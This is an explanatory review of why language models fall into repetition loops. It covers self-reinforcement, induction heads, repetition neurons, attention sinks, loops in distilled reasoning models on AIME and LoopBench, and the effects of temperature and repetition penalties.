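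Training data and model size don't fully determine whether a model keeps repeating a token. Vera Zúñiga compared two families of transformers, Pythia and GPT-Neo, both trained on the same large collection of text. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 43% of the runs ended on a token that kept predicting itself, compared with 5% in a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The larger GPT-Neo models usually reached the newline, as Pythia did, but did not stay on it. Vera Zúñiga warns that this measure uses only two tokens of context and may not carry over to longer text. It also can't refute experiments like Li's, which changed the training and observed the effect.

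### Probable text is not typical text

Holtzman and colleagues blame decoding that maximizes probability. Human text rarely stays predictable for long before a less probable, more informative word appears. They connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a method that makes every word as predictable as possible will produce text that nobody would write, even with a better model.

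If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, even though a real sequence almost always contains about 40 tails. A perfect model of the coin would produce 100 heads under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next outcome. Similarly, the most probable text under a perfect language model could be much duller than anything in its training data.

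A language model becomes more likely to repeat a sentence each time the sentence appears, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads stays the same after a run of heads. Grice's maxims don't explain the increase either. If people avoid stating the obvious, a model that has learned from them should make a sentence less probable once it has appeared. Holtzman's argument explains why greedy decoding produces poor text in general, but the evidence from training data better explains why that text so often loops.

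### Loops in recent instruction-tuned models

Chatbot users seldom see an endless loop. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning developers trained them further on requests and good answers. Li and colleagues tested whether this extra training or greater model size explains the reduced repetition. In OPT, a family of models without instruction tuning, repetition in greedily generated text fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Further growth helped little, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

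Before instruction tuning, 48% of the two-word sequences in text that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters generated greedily were repeats. Tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15%. Tuning the original model instead on instructions built from Wikipedia, which repeat themselves about twice as much as Alpaca, raised it to 54%. So the instruction format alone does not prevent loops. The two sets also differ in the kind of writing they ask for, which may account for some of the gap.

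*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (December 2025) also finds that several instruction-tuned models rarely loop, although severe loops have returned in models that write long chains of reasoning. How often models repeat themselves depends heavily on the model and the task. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or incoherent text in 6.8% of the outputs that models wrote with almost no prompt, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

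Self-reinforcement persists in instruction-tuned models. Chen and Wang repeated Xu's experiment on 11 of them, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using English and Chinese sentences and up to 200 copies. In every model, the odds of the copied token climbed steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the typical odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in a small Llama model to above 10 million to 1 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. By then, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, the models could no longer break out of 71% to 100% of the repeated passages.

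These figures describe what happens after a sentence has been repeated many times. To measure how often models reach that point on their own, Chen and Wang let them write up to 3,000 tokens with their developers' recommended sampling settings. They counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens recurred five or more times in a row and the repetitions covered at least 60 tokens.

| Model | Prose prompts | Structured prompts, such as tables and JSON |
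|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 16% |

In three other models, between 1% and 34% of the structured outputs looped. Structured text repeats its format, so each new row begins like the last one, and the output loops if the model copies the contents too. The low temperature of 0.6 seems to matter more than nucleus sampling. Without nucleus sampling, 53 of Qwen's 360 structured outputs still looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 59 at the recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, Qwen's count fell to 24 and Llama's fell from 54 to none.

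Loops also persist in document transcription. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, had models that read images transcribe 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Qwen2.5-VL 7B repeated itself until it hit the length limit on 2.4% of pages, the newer Qwen3-VL 8B on 5.7% and Gemma 3 4B on 34%. Extra training on correct transcriptions lowered Gemma's rate to 16%. Cardoso and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of outputs, marking the looping one as worse, and Gemma's rate fell to 4%. The remaining differences among the best models are tiny, since a fall from 1.0% to 0.4% means two looping pages instead of five.

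A program can also discourage loops while the model writes by lowering the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. A fixed penalty has a limited effect because each repetition makes the next more probable. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, subtracting 2 from a copied token's logit only raises the probability at which the loop becomes permanent from 0.9 to about 0.985, and many loops pass that level. Chen and Wang show that the penalty has to keep growing with the number of copies. When they added such a penalty to DRY, an existing method that penalises long matches, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero in 1,800 structured outputs.

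Penalties also suppress necessary repetition. In one test, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a strong penalty changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" because the usual wording had already appeared. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points because derivations have to reuse expressions. When users asked models to repeat text word for word, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%.

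## Whether one mechanism explains all repetition

Induction heads could explain much of what happens in a loop. They copy any phrase, and each repetition gives them one more match to attend to, so the copied tokens become more probable. But the one-word model of Fu and colleagues loops without attention. Several groups have therefore examined transformers during repetition to find out which components cause it and whether the same ones always do.

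### Two ways of making a model repeat

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) made Pythia language models repeat themselves in two ways. In the natural condition, the models continued ordinary passages from the Pile, the large text collection they were trained on. In the copying condition, the prompt contained a pattern that clearly called for copying. The main experiments used about 16,000 prompts on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and smaller experiments used 1,000 prompts on two other model sizes.

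Every copying prompt led to repetition in all three models. The natural prompts led to repetition 98.9% of the time in Pythia 70M (70 million parameters), 82.5% in Pythia 1.4B and 83.1% in Pythia 6.9B.

The repeated sequence, or cycle, was about 25 tokens long on average, except in the smallest model, which mostly produced very short ones. The two kinds of loop look alike in the generated text. Mahaut and Franzon compared them by tracking each token's probability over successive cycles, measuring each attention head's contribution, and using nucleus sampling to see how easily the loops could be disturbed.

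In Pythia 1.4B, the copying prompts strongly activated only a few heads, around the second cycle. Some other heads increasingly counteracted the repetition as it continued, much like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. With natural prompts, the activity started early and was spread over many heads across the network.

The model also became confident at different times. In the natural condition, its next-token distribution was sharply peaked from the early cycles. In the copying condition, the model was unsure at first and became confident around the second cycle, once the context contained enough of a pattern to copy. After several cycles, it was very confident in both.

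Under nucleus sampling, loops from copying prompts changed less than loops from natural prompts. One copying prompt used the title of a film download page, and the model repeated the same title at thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Given a similar title as a natural prompt, the model named a different film at a threshold of 1 and did not loop. Across the whole set, nearly all continuations still repeated at thresholds below 0.5, but often with different words than under greedy decoding. When the prompt already contained several cycles, the sampled text in the copying condition closely matched the greedy loop even at high thresholds, while the repeated words in the natural condition kept varying.

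The two conditions differ in more than the cause of the repetition, which weakens the comparison. A copying prompt supplies a pattern from the start, whereas a natural prompt usually doesn't, so some of the differences in the early cycles may only reflect how much repeated text the model had to work with. Consistent with this, the two conditions became more alike in later cycles. Model size also matters, since Pythia 70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The results for Pythia 6.9B are less reliable because Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision.

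### Repetition before the copying circuit exists

Evidence from training is harder to explain with a single mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon found that the attention heads behind the copying condition specialised gradually over training, while natural repetition appeared early and had no identifiable circuit. If a model repeats itself before its copying heads develop, those heads can't be the cause of that early repetition.

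*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models waste computing time, describes natural repetition as a degenerate fallback in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If most heads attend to line breaks, the current vector receives almost no information specific to this point in the text, and the model predicts whatever it would without that information.

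*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) supports the idea that an early form of repetition needs no copying circuit. It studied small transformers on artificial tasks where the loss stays flat for a long time and then suddenly drops. During the flat period, the models' outputs were strongly repetitive, and their hidden states at different positions had become nearly parallel. The output layer scores each token by its dot product with the hidden state, so hidden states that point in the same direction rank the tokens in the same order. Under greedy decoding, such a model writes the same token at every position without looking up earlier occurrences.

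Learning where to attend was the slow step. Intervening on attention changed both the length of the flat period and the severity of the repetition. The same repetition and nearly parallel states also occurred early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of full-sized language models, so they are not limited to the artificial tasks.

In theory, self-reinforcement can also occur without induction heads, which need at least two layers. The survey describes a proof by Ildiz and colleagues (2024) that a single layer of self-attention is equivalent to a Markov chain whose probabilities depend on the context. As this model generates text, the tokens already most common in the context become increasingly likely, until the output shrinks to one token or a small group of them. This is more like a simple cache of recent words than phrase completion, because it depends on how often a token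 has occurred, not on what came before it.

If repetition is a fallback, a model repeats when it has no better continuation. According to the survey, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) varied model size, amount of training and instruction tuning, and found that as uncertainty grew, models moved from correct facts to invented ones, then to degraded text and finally to verbatim repetition. This fits the very high repetition rate of Pythia 70M, but Pythia 6.9B looped as often as Pythia 1.4B, so more knowledge did not reduce loops between those two sizes. The fallback explanation is also hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured early in natural loops. A model could be uncertain what the text should be about and still assign high probability to the next word of a phrase it has begun to repeat, but their measurements don't separate these two kinds of certainty.

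### The case for induction heads alone

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue instead that a model loops when its induction heads dominate the output so much that the other heads no longer affect it. They call this dominance "toxicity."

Wang and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a given token between 2 and 512 times. For requests above eight, the researchers wrote the first eight copies themselves. All the models tended to produce too many copies, and the excess grew abruptly as the requested number rose, until responses ran past the length limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models do not merely miscount, because miscounting would make them stop too early about as often as too late.

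To find the induction heads, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. In the clean run, the model reads a string of random tokens that contains a pair, such as A B, and ends with A, so the right continuation is B. In the corrupted run, a random token replaces the B. The researchers then repeat the corrupted run with one head's output taken from the clean run and calculate

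importance = (patched logit of B − corrupted logit of B) / (clean logit of B − corrupted logit of B).

If the logit of B is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 6 after patching, the head has restored a quarter of the difference and its importance is 0.25. Wang and colleagues labelled the top 2% of heads as induction heads, which is about 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. The toxicity ratio τ at each step of generation is these heads' share of the total importance of all heads:

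τ = Σ |importance| over induction heads / Σ |importance| over all heads.

A step counts as toxic if τ is at least 0.65. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio rose sharply over 512 generated tokens when the model had to repeat a token 512 times, but stayed fairly low on two ordinary question-answering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also measured entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy started at 4.8 and fell at a rate of 1.7 in toxic conditions, while in normal conditions it started at 5.2 and fell at a rate of 0.3.

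This shows that induction heads are very active when a model repeats a word on request, but repeating a word on request is itself copying. Mahaut and Franzon also found that a few heads were responsible for most of the repetition in their copying condition, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they find the heads using artificial copying tasks, which may not reflect repetition in natural text. The toxicity ratio has a related problem. It ranks heads by how well they restore a copied token, so it should be high whenever the task is copying, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Benchmark questions often have no token to copy, so it is less clear what the ratio measures on them.

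Wang and colleagues' mathematical proof that toxicity makes entropy collapse adds little to the argument. It assumes that entropy is at its maximum before each step, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely, but a model that has started to repeat a word is far from that state. The proof also assumes that the induction heads already dominate the logits, which is what needs explaining.

Two findings suggest that induction heads don't explain all repetition. Models tended to repeat common tokens endlessly, especially numbers and simple words, but often stopped repeating rare ones early. Induction heads copy random tokens as readily as familiar ones, so some other part of the model must cause the difference. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, ablating induction heads even increased local repetition, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that they cause all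 of it.

### Turning the induction heads down

If induction heads are too strong, weakening them should reduce repetition. Wang and colleagues divided the output of each induction head by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step, and left the other heads alone. With natural logarithms, the induction heads keep about 40% of their output at step 10, 22% at step 100 and 16% at step 512. If they have 65% of the total importance before scaling, their share falls to about 29% at step 100.

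The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B when it had to repeat a token 512 times, along with the perplexity of the text it generated on stories, technical writing and conversation.

| Change to the induction heads | Copies produced when asked for 512 | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ran past the length limit | 2.21 |
| Divided by log(t + 2) | 118.9 | 2.25 |
| Divided by t | 186.7 | 2.27 |
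| Halved throughout | Ran past the length limit | 2.31 |

Both methods of progressively weakening the heads ended the endless repetition, which is causal evidence that induction heads sustain it in this setting. It is less clear whether they restored control. Wang and colleagues write that the model with logarithmic scaling followed requests accurately up to 512 copies, but their own comparison gives 118.9, less than a quarter of that. Dividing by t came closer to the request by the same measure, although they prefer the logarithm. Their figures are consistent with the model having stopped looping because it became worse at repeating.

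The role of the constant 2 is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues report that a constant of 1 failed to suppress repetition and that a constant of 10 impaired learning from examples. By step 100, however, the versions with constants of 1, 2 and 10 divide the heads' output by 4.62, 4.62 and 4.70, so they can differ noticeably only in the first few steps.

The perplexities are poor evidence that the scaling is harmless. Generated text can have low perplexity and still be severely repetitive, as the greedy output of GPT-2 Large showed, and an average over stories and conversations would hardly change if the model lost the ability to copy exactly. The scaling also applies at every step, whether or not the model is in a loop, so a model that needs to reproduce a name or a line of code late in a long answer would have to do so with heads at a fifth of their normal strength.

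### Neurons that respond to repetition

Besides attention heads, a transformer has feed-forward layers, whose individual units are often called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. They used four models, three English and one Japanese, with roughly 1.8 to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that the model had written from a random opening. In each text, the same ten-token sequence occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

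The method scores each neuron by its average activation over the 30 tokens from the start of the sequence's second appearance, minus its average over the 30 tokens before. The highest-scoring neurons are called repetition neurons. Only a small number scored high. In Gemma 2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued, much as the probability of a repeated sentence does.

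In all four models, the last layer held the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons drive the model to copy.

A neuron could respond to repetition without causing it, so Hiraoka and Inui also set the neurons to zero from the point where each of 100 new texts had begun to repeat, then let the model continue. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings, while switching off randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. Perplexity hardly worsened. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, and they list the other 70% as an open question. These loops arose from the models' own writing, so they resemble Mahaut and Franzon's natural condition, where no small set of components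 seemed to control repetition.

Switching the neurons on had the opposite effect. Hiraoka and Inui took 100 texts without repetition and added 1 to the activation of the repetition neurons from the 51st token onwards. This made more of the texts loop, and the effect was larger than when they did the same to random neurons. In one example, Gemma 2B finished the sentence it was writing about stainless steel sink drains, then copied sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context and not just tokens that are easy to repeat.

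However, activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, which Hiraoka and Inui take as a sign that unstable hidden states can cause repetition too. This control is important because it means a component does not have to be specialised for copying to push a model into a loop. Almost any large enough disturbance may do it, which would make repetition a common result of malfunction.

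Repetition neurons don't consistently appear in the same layers as induction heads either. In Gemma 2B, both were concentrated in two parts of the network, but the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B, the two did not match strongly. Some early peaks in repetition neurons coincided instead with heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, whereas induction heads attend to the token after that copy.

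### What switching off these components costs

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui tested whether a model could repeat less without losing its ability to learn patterns from examples in the prompt. They switched off repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, their layer-by-layer analysis showed that repetition neurons often work downstream of induction heads and strengthen the signal to copy. If so, switching off those neurons would probably weaken useful copying as well as repetitive loops.

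Yao, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for larger units than single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, so each tends to stand for one thing. They first examined the logits to locate the layers most involved in repetition, then searched those layers for repetition features. Stimulating these features made the model repeat both single tokens and whole paragraphs, and deactivating them reduced the repetition.

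The experiment shows that the model has an internal signal for repetition that can be turned up and down, but not where that signal comes from. If copying heads and a fallback state both activated the same features, intervening on those features would reduce both kinds of loop, so we couldn't infer from the intervention's success whether there was one cause or two.

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models without any loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, so the models gained nothing from learning to copy them. Their verbatim copying fell by 66%, yet they did better than ordinary models on 13 of 21 tasks in which they had to learn from examples and the answer did not appear in the prompt. Much of a model's ability to learn from context therefore survives a large drop in exact copying, but such a model would be worse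 at reproducing a quotation, a serial number or a line of code.

Models can also copy in more than one way. Besides the heads that copy individual tokens, some models have heads that copy whole words as units of meaning and help with translation. When researchers ablated the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have reproduced exactly. A model with weakened induction heads might therefore stop repeating the same words but keep repeating the same content, which a count of repeated tokens would not detect. Wang and colleagues list repetition of meaning as an open question.

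### When a repeated word stops repeating

Models can also fail to repeat when they should. When a user asks a model to repeat a single word many times, it may do so for a while and then start writing unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks. In many transformers, the first token of a text receives a very large share of the attention, whatever that token is. Heads can attend to it when they have nothing useful to attend to, as induction heads do when there is no match, and models need this to write fluently.

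Yona and colleagues identified the two-stage circuit that creates the sink. An attention layer at the start of the network marks the first token. A particular neuron then responds to the mark and makes that token's hidden state much larger, which causes heads in later layers to attend to it. A long run of one word disrupts the first stage because the early layer also marks the later copies. These copies become sinks too, with abnormally high attention, and the model's output diverges from the repetition.

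The way attention averages over tokens suggests why a run of identical tokens would confuse the early layer. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so it receives only its own content. Suppose a prompt has ten other tokens followed by copies of one word, and an early head spreads its attention evenly. After ten copies, half of what the latest copy receives comes from the word itself. After 990 copies, the share is 99%. The layers above then get almost the same input at that position as they would if the word stood alone at the start of a text.

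A repeated sentence should not cause this effect as easily, because an early head that attends to it still receives a mixture of different words. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw the probability of repeated sentences climb and then level off over 100 copies, and why Chen and Wang saw no general collapse after 200. Yona and colleagues found that some sequences without any repetition disrupt the same circuit, so the disruption depends on what the early layer receives, not on repetition itself.

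Wang and colleagues reported models that could not stop repeating a word, while Yona and colleagues reported models that could not keep repeating one. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang's models often stopped early on rare tokens, and the evidence that they repeated endlessly rests partly on response length, which would also increase if a model drifted into other text. The outcome probably depends on the model, the word and the length of the run.

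Self-reinforcement is therefore a tendency that holds over a certain range, and a long enough run of a single word can reverse it. A loop may not be permanent, because the copied tokens may not stay probable enough to sustain it after thousands of copies. If the sink circuit fails and their probability drops, the model leaves the loop, and what it writes next may have nothing to do with the user's request.

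## Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On a math problem, it may restate the question, try an approach, find a mistake and start again, often for thousands of tokens. Developers mostly build these models in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. With distillation, a smaller student model trains on chains of thought generated by a stronger teacher model.

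Instruction tuning had made endless loops uncommon in chatbots, but they returned with reasoning models. One likely reason is that reasoning models write longer outputs. If a model had a 1% chance of entering a loop in every 1,000 tokens, a chain of 30,000 tokens would loop 26% of the time. Chains of thought also contain many steps that lead back to an earlier point, such as restating the problem or checking a result again, and a model learns these steps along with the useful ones.

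*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) finds that, across several models, longer chains of thought contain a larger share of repeated four-token sequences, with Qwen3.5 4B as the extreme case. This doesn't show that length causes loops, because a loop that runs to the length limit also makes a chain long.

### Loops on competition problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

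This is a strict definition. When the researchers required only 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, QwQ-32B's measured looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra responses and found that nearly all of them were just reusing an expression normally. The table shows how often two families of models looped under greedy decoding by the strict definition.

| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
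|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B in the last column | 30% | 10% | 4% |

A student model that exactly learned its teacher's next-token distributions would loop no more often than the teacher. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped about seven times as often as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what a model has learned are a key cause of loops.

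Harder problems also led to more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. Under greedy decoding, the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones. Greedy responses to the same problem tend to be nearly identical, so each percentage is effectively based on about 20 responses. The Phi-4 reasoning family was the one exception. Its models often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it, and they had more chances to do this on easy problems.

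### Hedging between steps that look alike

Suppose the training text takes a useful step forward with probability 1 − p and an easy step back, such as restating the problem, with probability p. The useful step is different in each of n equally common situations, and the student cannot tell the situations apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives q₀ to the step back and q₁ to qₙ to the n possible steps forward, its average loss is

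loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ ln qᵢ.

Pipis and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when q₀ = p and every qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives each of the five steps forward a probability of 0.14 and the step back a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, although the training text went forward 70% of the time. At p = 0.3, the same happens for any n of three or more.

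Training favors this hedging because the logarithmic loss is very high when the student gives the correct step a low probability. If the student gave one forward step a probability of 0.66 and the other four 0.01 each, its average loss on the forward steps would be 3.77, compared with 1.97 if it gave all five 0.14.

The researchers tested the idea by training a transformer with about 85 million parameters to find its way through small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At every node, the training examples move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice of branch, which requires tracing the goal back through a shuffled list of connections.

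Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the right one was easier to learn, the loops disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. Only the branch length changed, so this is good evidence that the difficulty of the choice caused the loops.

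The smallest OpenThinker3 model seemed to do something similar on an AIME problem about pairs of letters, where it kept restating that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the model and 50 from its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the model's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. The model gave too little probability to useful steps here, but one problem cannot show that it was spreading probability across steps it could not tell apart.

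### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when it has learned almost the right probabilities. In another version of the graph task, the training examples choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal is not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same branches each time it returned. Greedy decoding turned this small preference into a fixed choice. On average, the model visited its most frequent branch 11.8 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

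Copying its own earlier choices does not fully explain why the model keeps preferring the same branch. Pipis and colleagues checked the branch the model ranked second, which greedy decoding never takes. That branch was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the top-ranked branch. The model had not chosen the second-ranked branch, so it could not have been copying that choice, and at least part of the preference came from its learned probabilities.

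When the training examples made already visited branches less likely, the loops disappeared and greedy decoding always reached the goal. The researchers suggest training reasoning models on examples that try something new when they return to the same decision.

The smallest OpenThinker3 model showed a similar pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times. Starting from the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and the student did so in 19. This gap is much larger than the errors in the graph task, so hedging may have contributed too.

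### How copying makes a loop hard to leave

Neither of these causes requires the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. In the hedging task, the probability of going back stayed near 0.3 no matter how often the model had gone back, yet greedy decoding still looped.

Pipis and colleagues then replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. The model's probability of going back now rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A perfect predictor would also do this, for the same reason that certainty rises along a repeated phrase. One round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping walk, so each round trip multiplies the odds of a looping walk by almost five. Starting from 1 in 1,000, a looping walk becomes more likely than an ordinary one on the fifth round trip. After six, the perfect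 predictor's probability of going back is about 0.95.

With these examples in the training data, loops became far more frequent at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. The task with small recurring errors needed more looping examples. With 1% looping examples, the probability of the favourite branch rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers had found a fault in how training handled filler tokens and retrained the graph models. The fault did not affect the AIME results.

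Large training datasets probably contain some documents that repeat the same text many times, which could lead real models to do the same. In the two OpenThinker3 responses that the researchers examined in detail, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

Repetitive text can also make a stronger model loop. Late in the divisibility problem, the student kept listing the same sums of three digits. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, all five continuations got stuck in the same loop, although the teacher had easily recovered from the earlier contradiction.

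### What a higher temperature fixes

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at temperatures of 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The table shows the effect of different temperatures in the hedging example, for a student that gives the step back a probability of 0.3 and each of five steps forward 0.14.

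| Temperature | Step back | Right step forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

A higher temperature makes it easy to leave the loop, but no temperature can raise the probability of the right step above one in six, because raising the temperature only makes the six options more equally likely. That step occurred 70% of the time in the training text. At a temperature of 1, the student needs about seven attempts on average to find it, while a perfect learner needs between one and two.

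The trained graph model behaved similarly. In a version of the hedging task where the examples sometimes explored wrong branches, its walks at a temperature of 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and 72% of them reached the goal. But in the task with small recurring errors, all the higher temperatures raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and walks at a temperature of 1 were the right length. Raising the temperature therefore works well for small errors but poorly for large ones. On the AIME problems, higher temperatures removed most loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

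Measurements on compressed models fit this account. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models whose weights had been reduced to 2 bits each, which damages small models more than large ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 lowered the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 94.6% to 90.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

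Sampling also seems to remove exact repetition more readily than it stops a model from repeating the same reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted a loop whenever a model repeatedly resumed from a step it had already rejected, even if the wording changed. On AIME 2025 problems, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 83% of its wrong answers with greedy decoding and 48% with nucleus sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52% and 38%.

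Loops are even harder to avoid in very long outputs. When *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) forced models to write 16,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, 95 to 100% of the texts ended in a loop under nucleus sampling, and 41% did so even with sampling from the full distribution. For methods that allow improbable tokens, raising the temperature removed the loops only by turning the text into nonsense. These rates are higher than they would be in normal use, because the models were forced to continue past their natural end, when there was little left to write.

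### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Three of its seven tasks are calculations to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division, and Newton's method, which finds a root by successive approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning around obstacles, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and logical paradoxes. The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

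The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which the same digits recur for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentences recur. At a temperature of 0.6, twelve open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62% of the LoopBench problems, but on no more than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems (3 out of 30). These models ran with a mild repetition penalty, which is probably part of the reason their AIME rates were lower than in the Pipis experiment.

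Statement loops were largely confined to reasoning models. At the same temperature, they made up 4 to 45% of the reasoning models' LoopBench responses and less than 3% of the responses from models without reasoning training. Numerical loops occurred at similar rates in both groups. Temperature affected the two kinds of loop differently. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowered statement loops from 61% to 4% but numerical loops only from 31% to 15%. The same increase raised numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning from 20% to 39%.

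The commercial and other models that the researchers accessed online looped less than most of the open models. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.4%, and most of these loops were numerical. These models, all from 2025, ran at their providers' default settings, so the comparison with the open models is loose.

Some of the numerical loops may not be failures. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row, which would count as a numerical loop if the model writes each digit as one token. The statement loops are better evidence of a model getting stuck.

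### Meaning repeats before wording

To see how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states of each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups of similar ones. The text was cycling through the same few groups well before the exact wording repeated. In this phase, the sentences repeated the same doubts in different words, with openings such as "Wait" and "But". The OpenThinker3 response about pairs of letters also restated one fact in new words until it was repeating the same wording.

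An induction head can copy little while the wording keeps changing, which limits how much exact copying can explain. Copying probably takes over once two passages happen to match closely. At about that point, Duan and colleagues saw the model's uncertainty drop abruptly to almost zero.

The groups are only a rough measure of meaning, because sentences that express hesitation may end up together even when they are about different ideas. The researchers also used the hidden states to predict statement loops before they started. In eight models, their detector caught 64 to 76% of the loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, but it raised a false alarm on 24 to 34% of normal responses. These false alarms suggest that many chains of thought go through a similar phase and get out of it.

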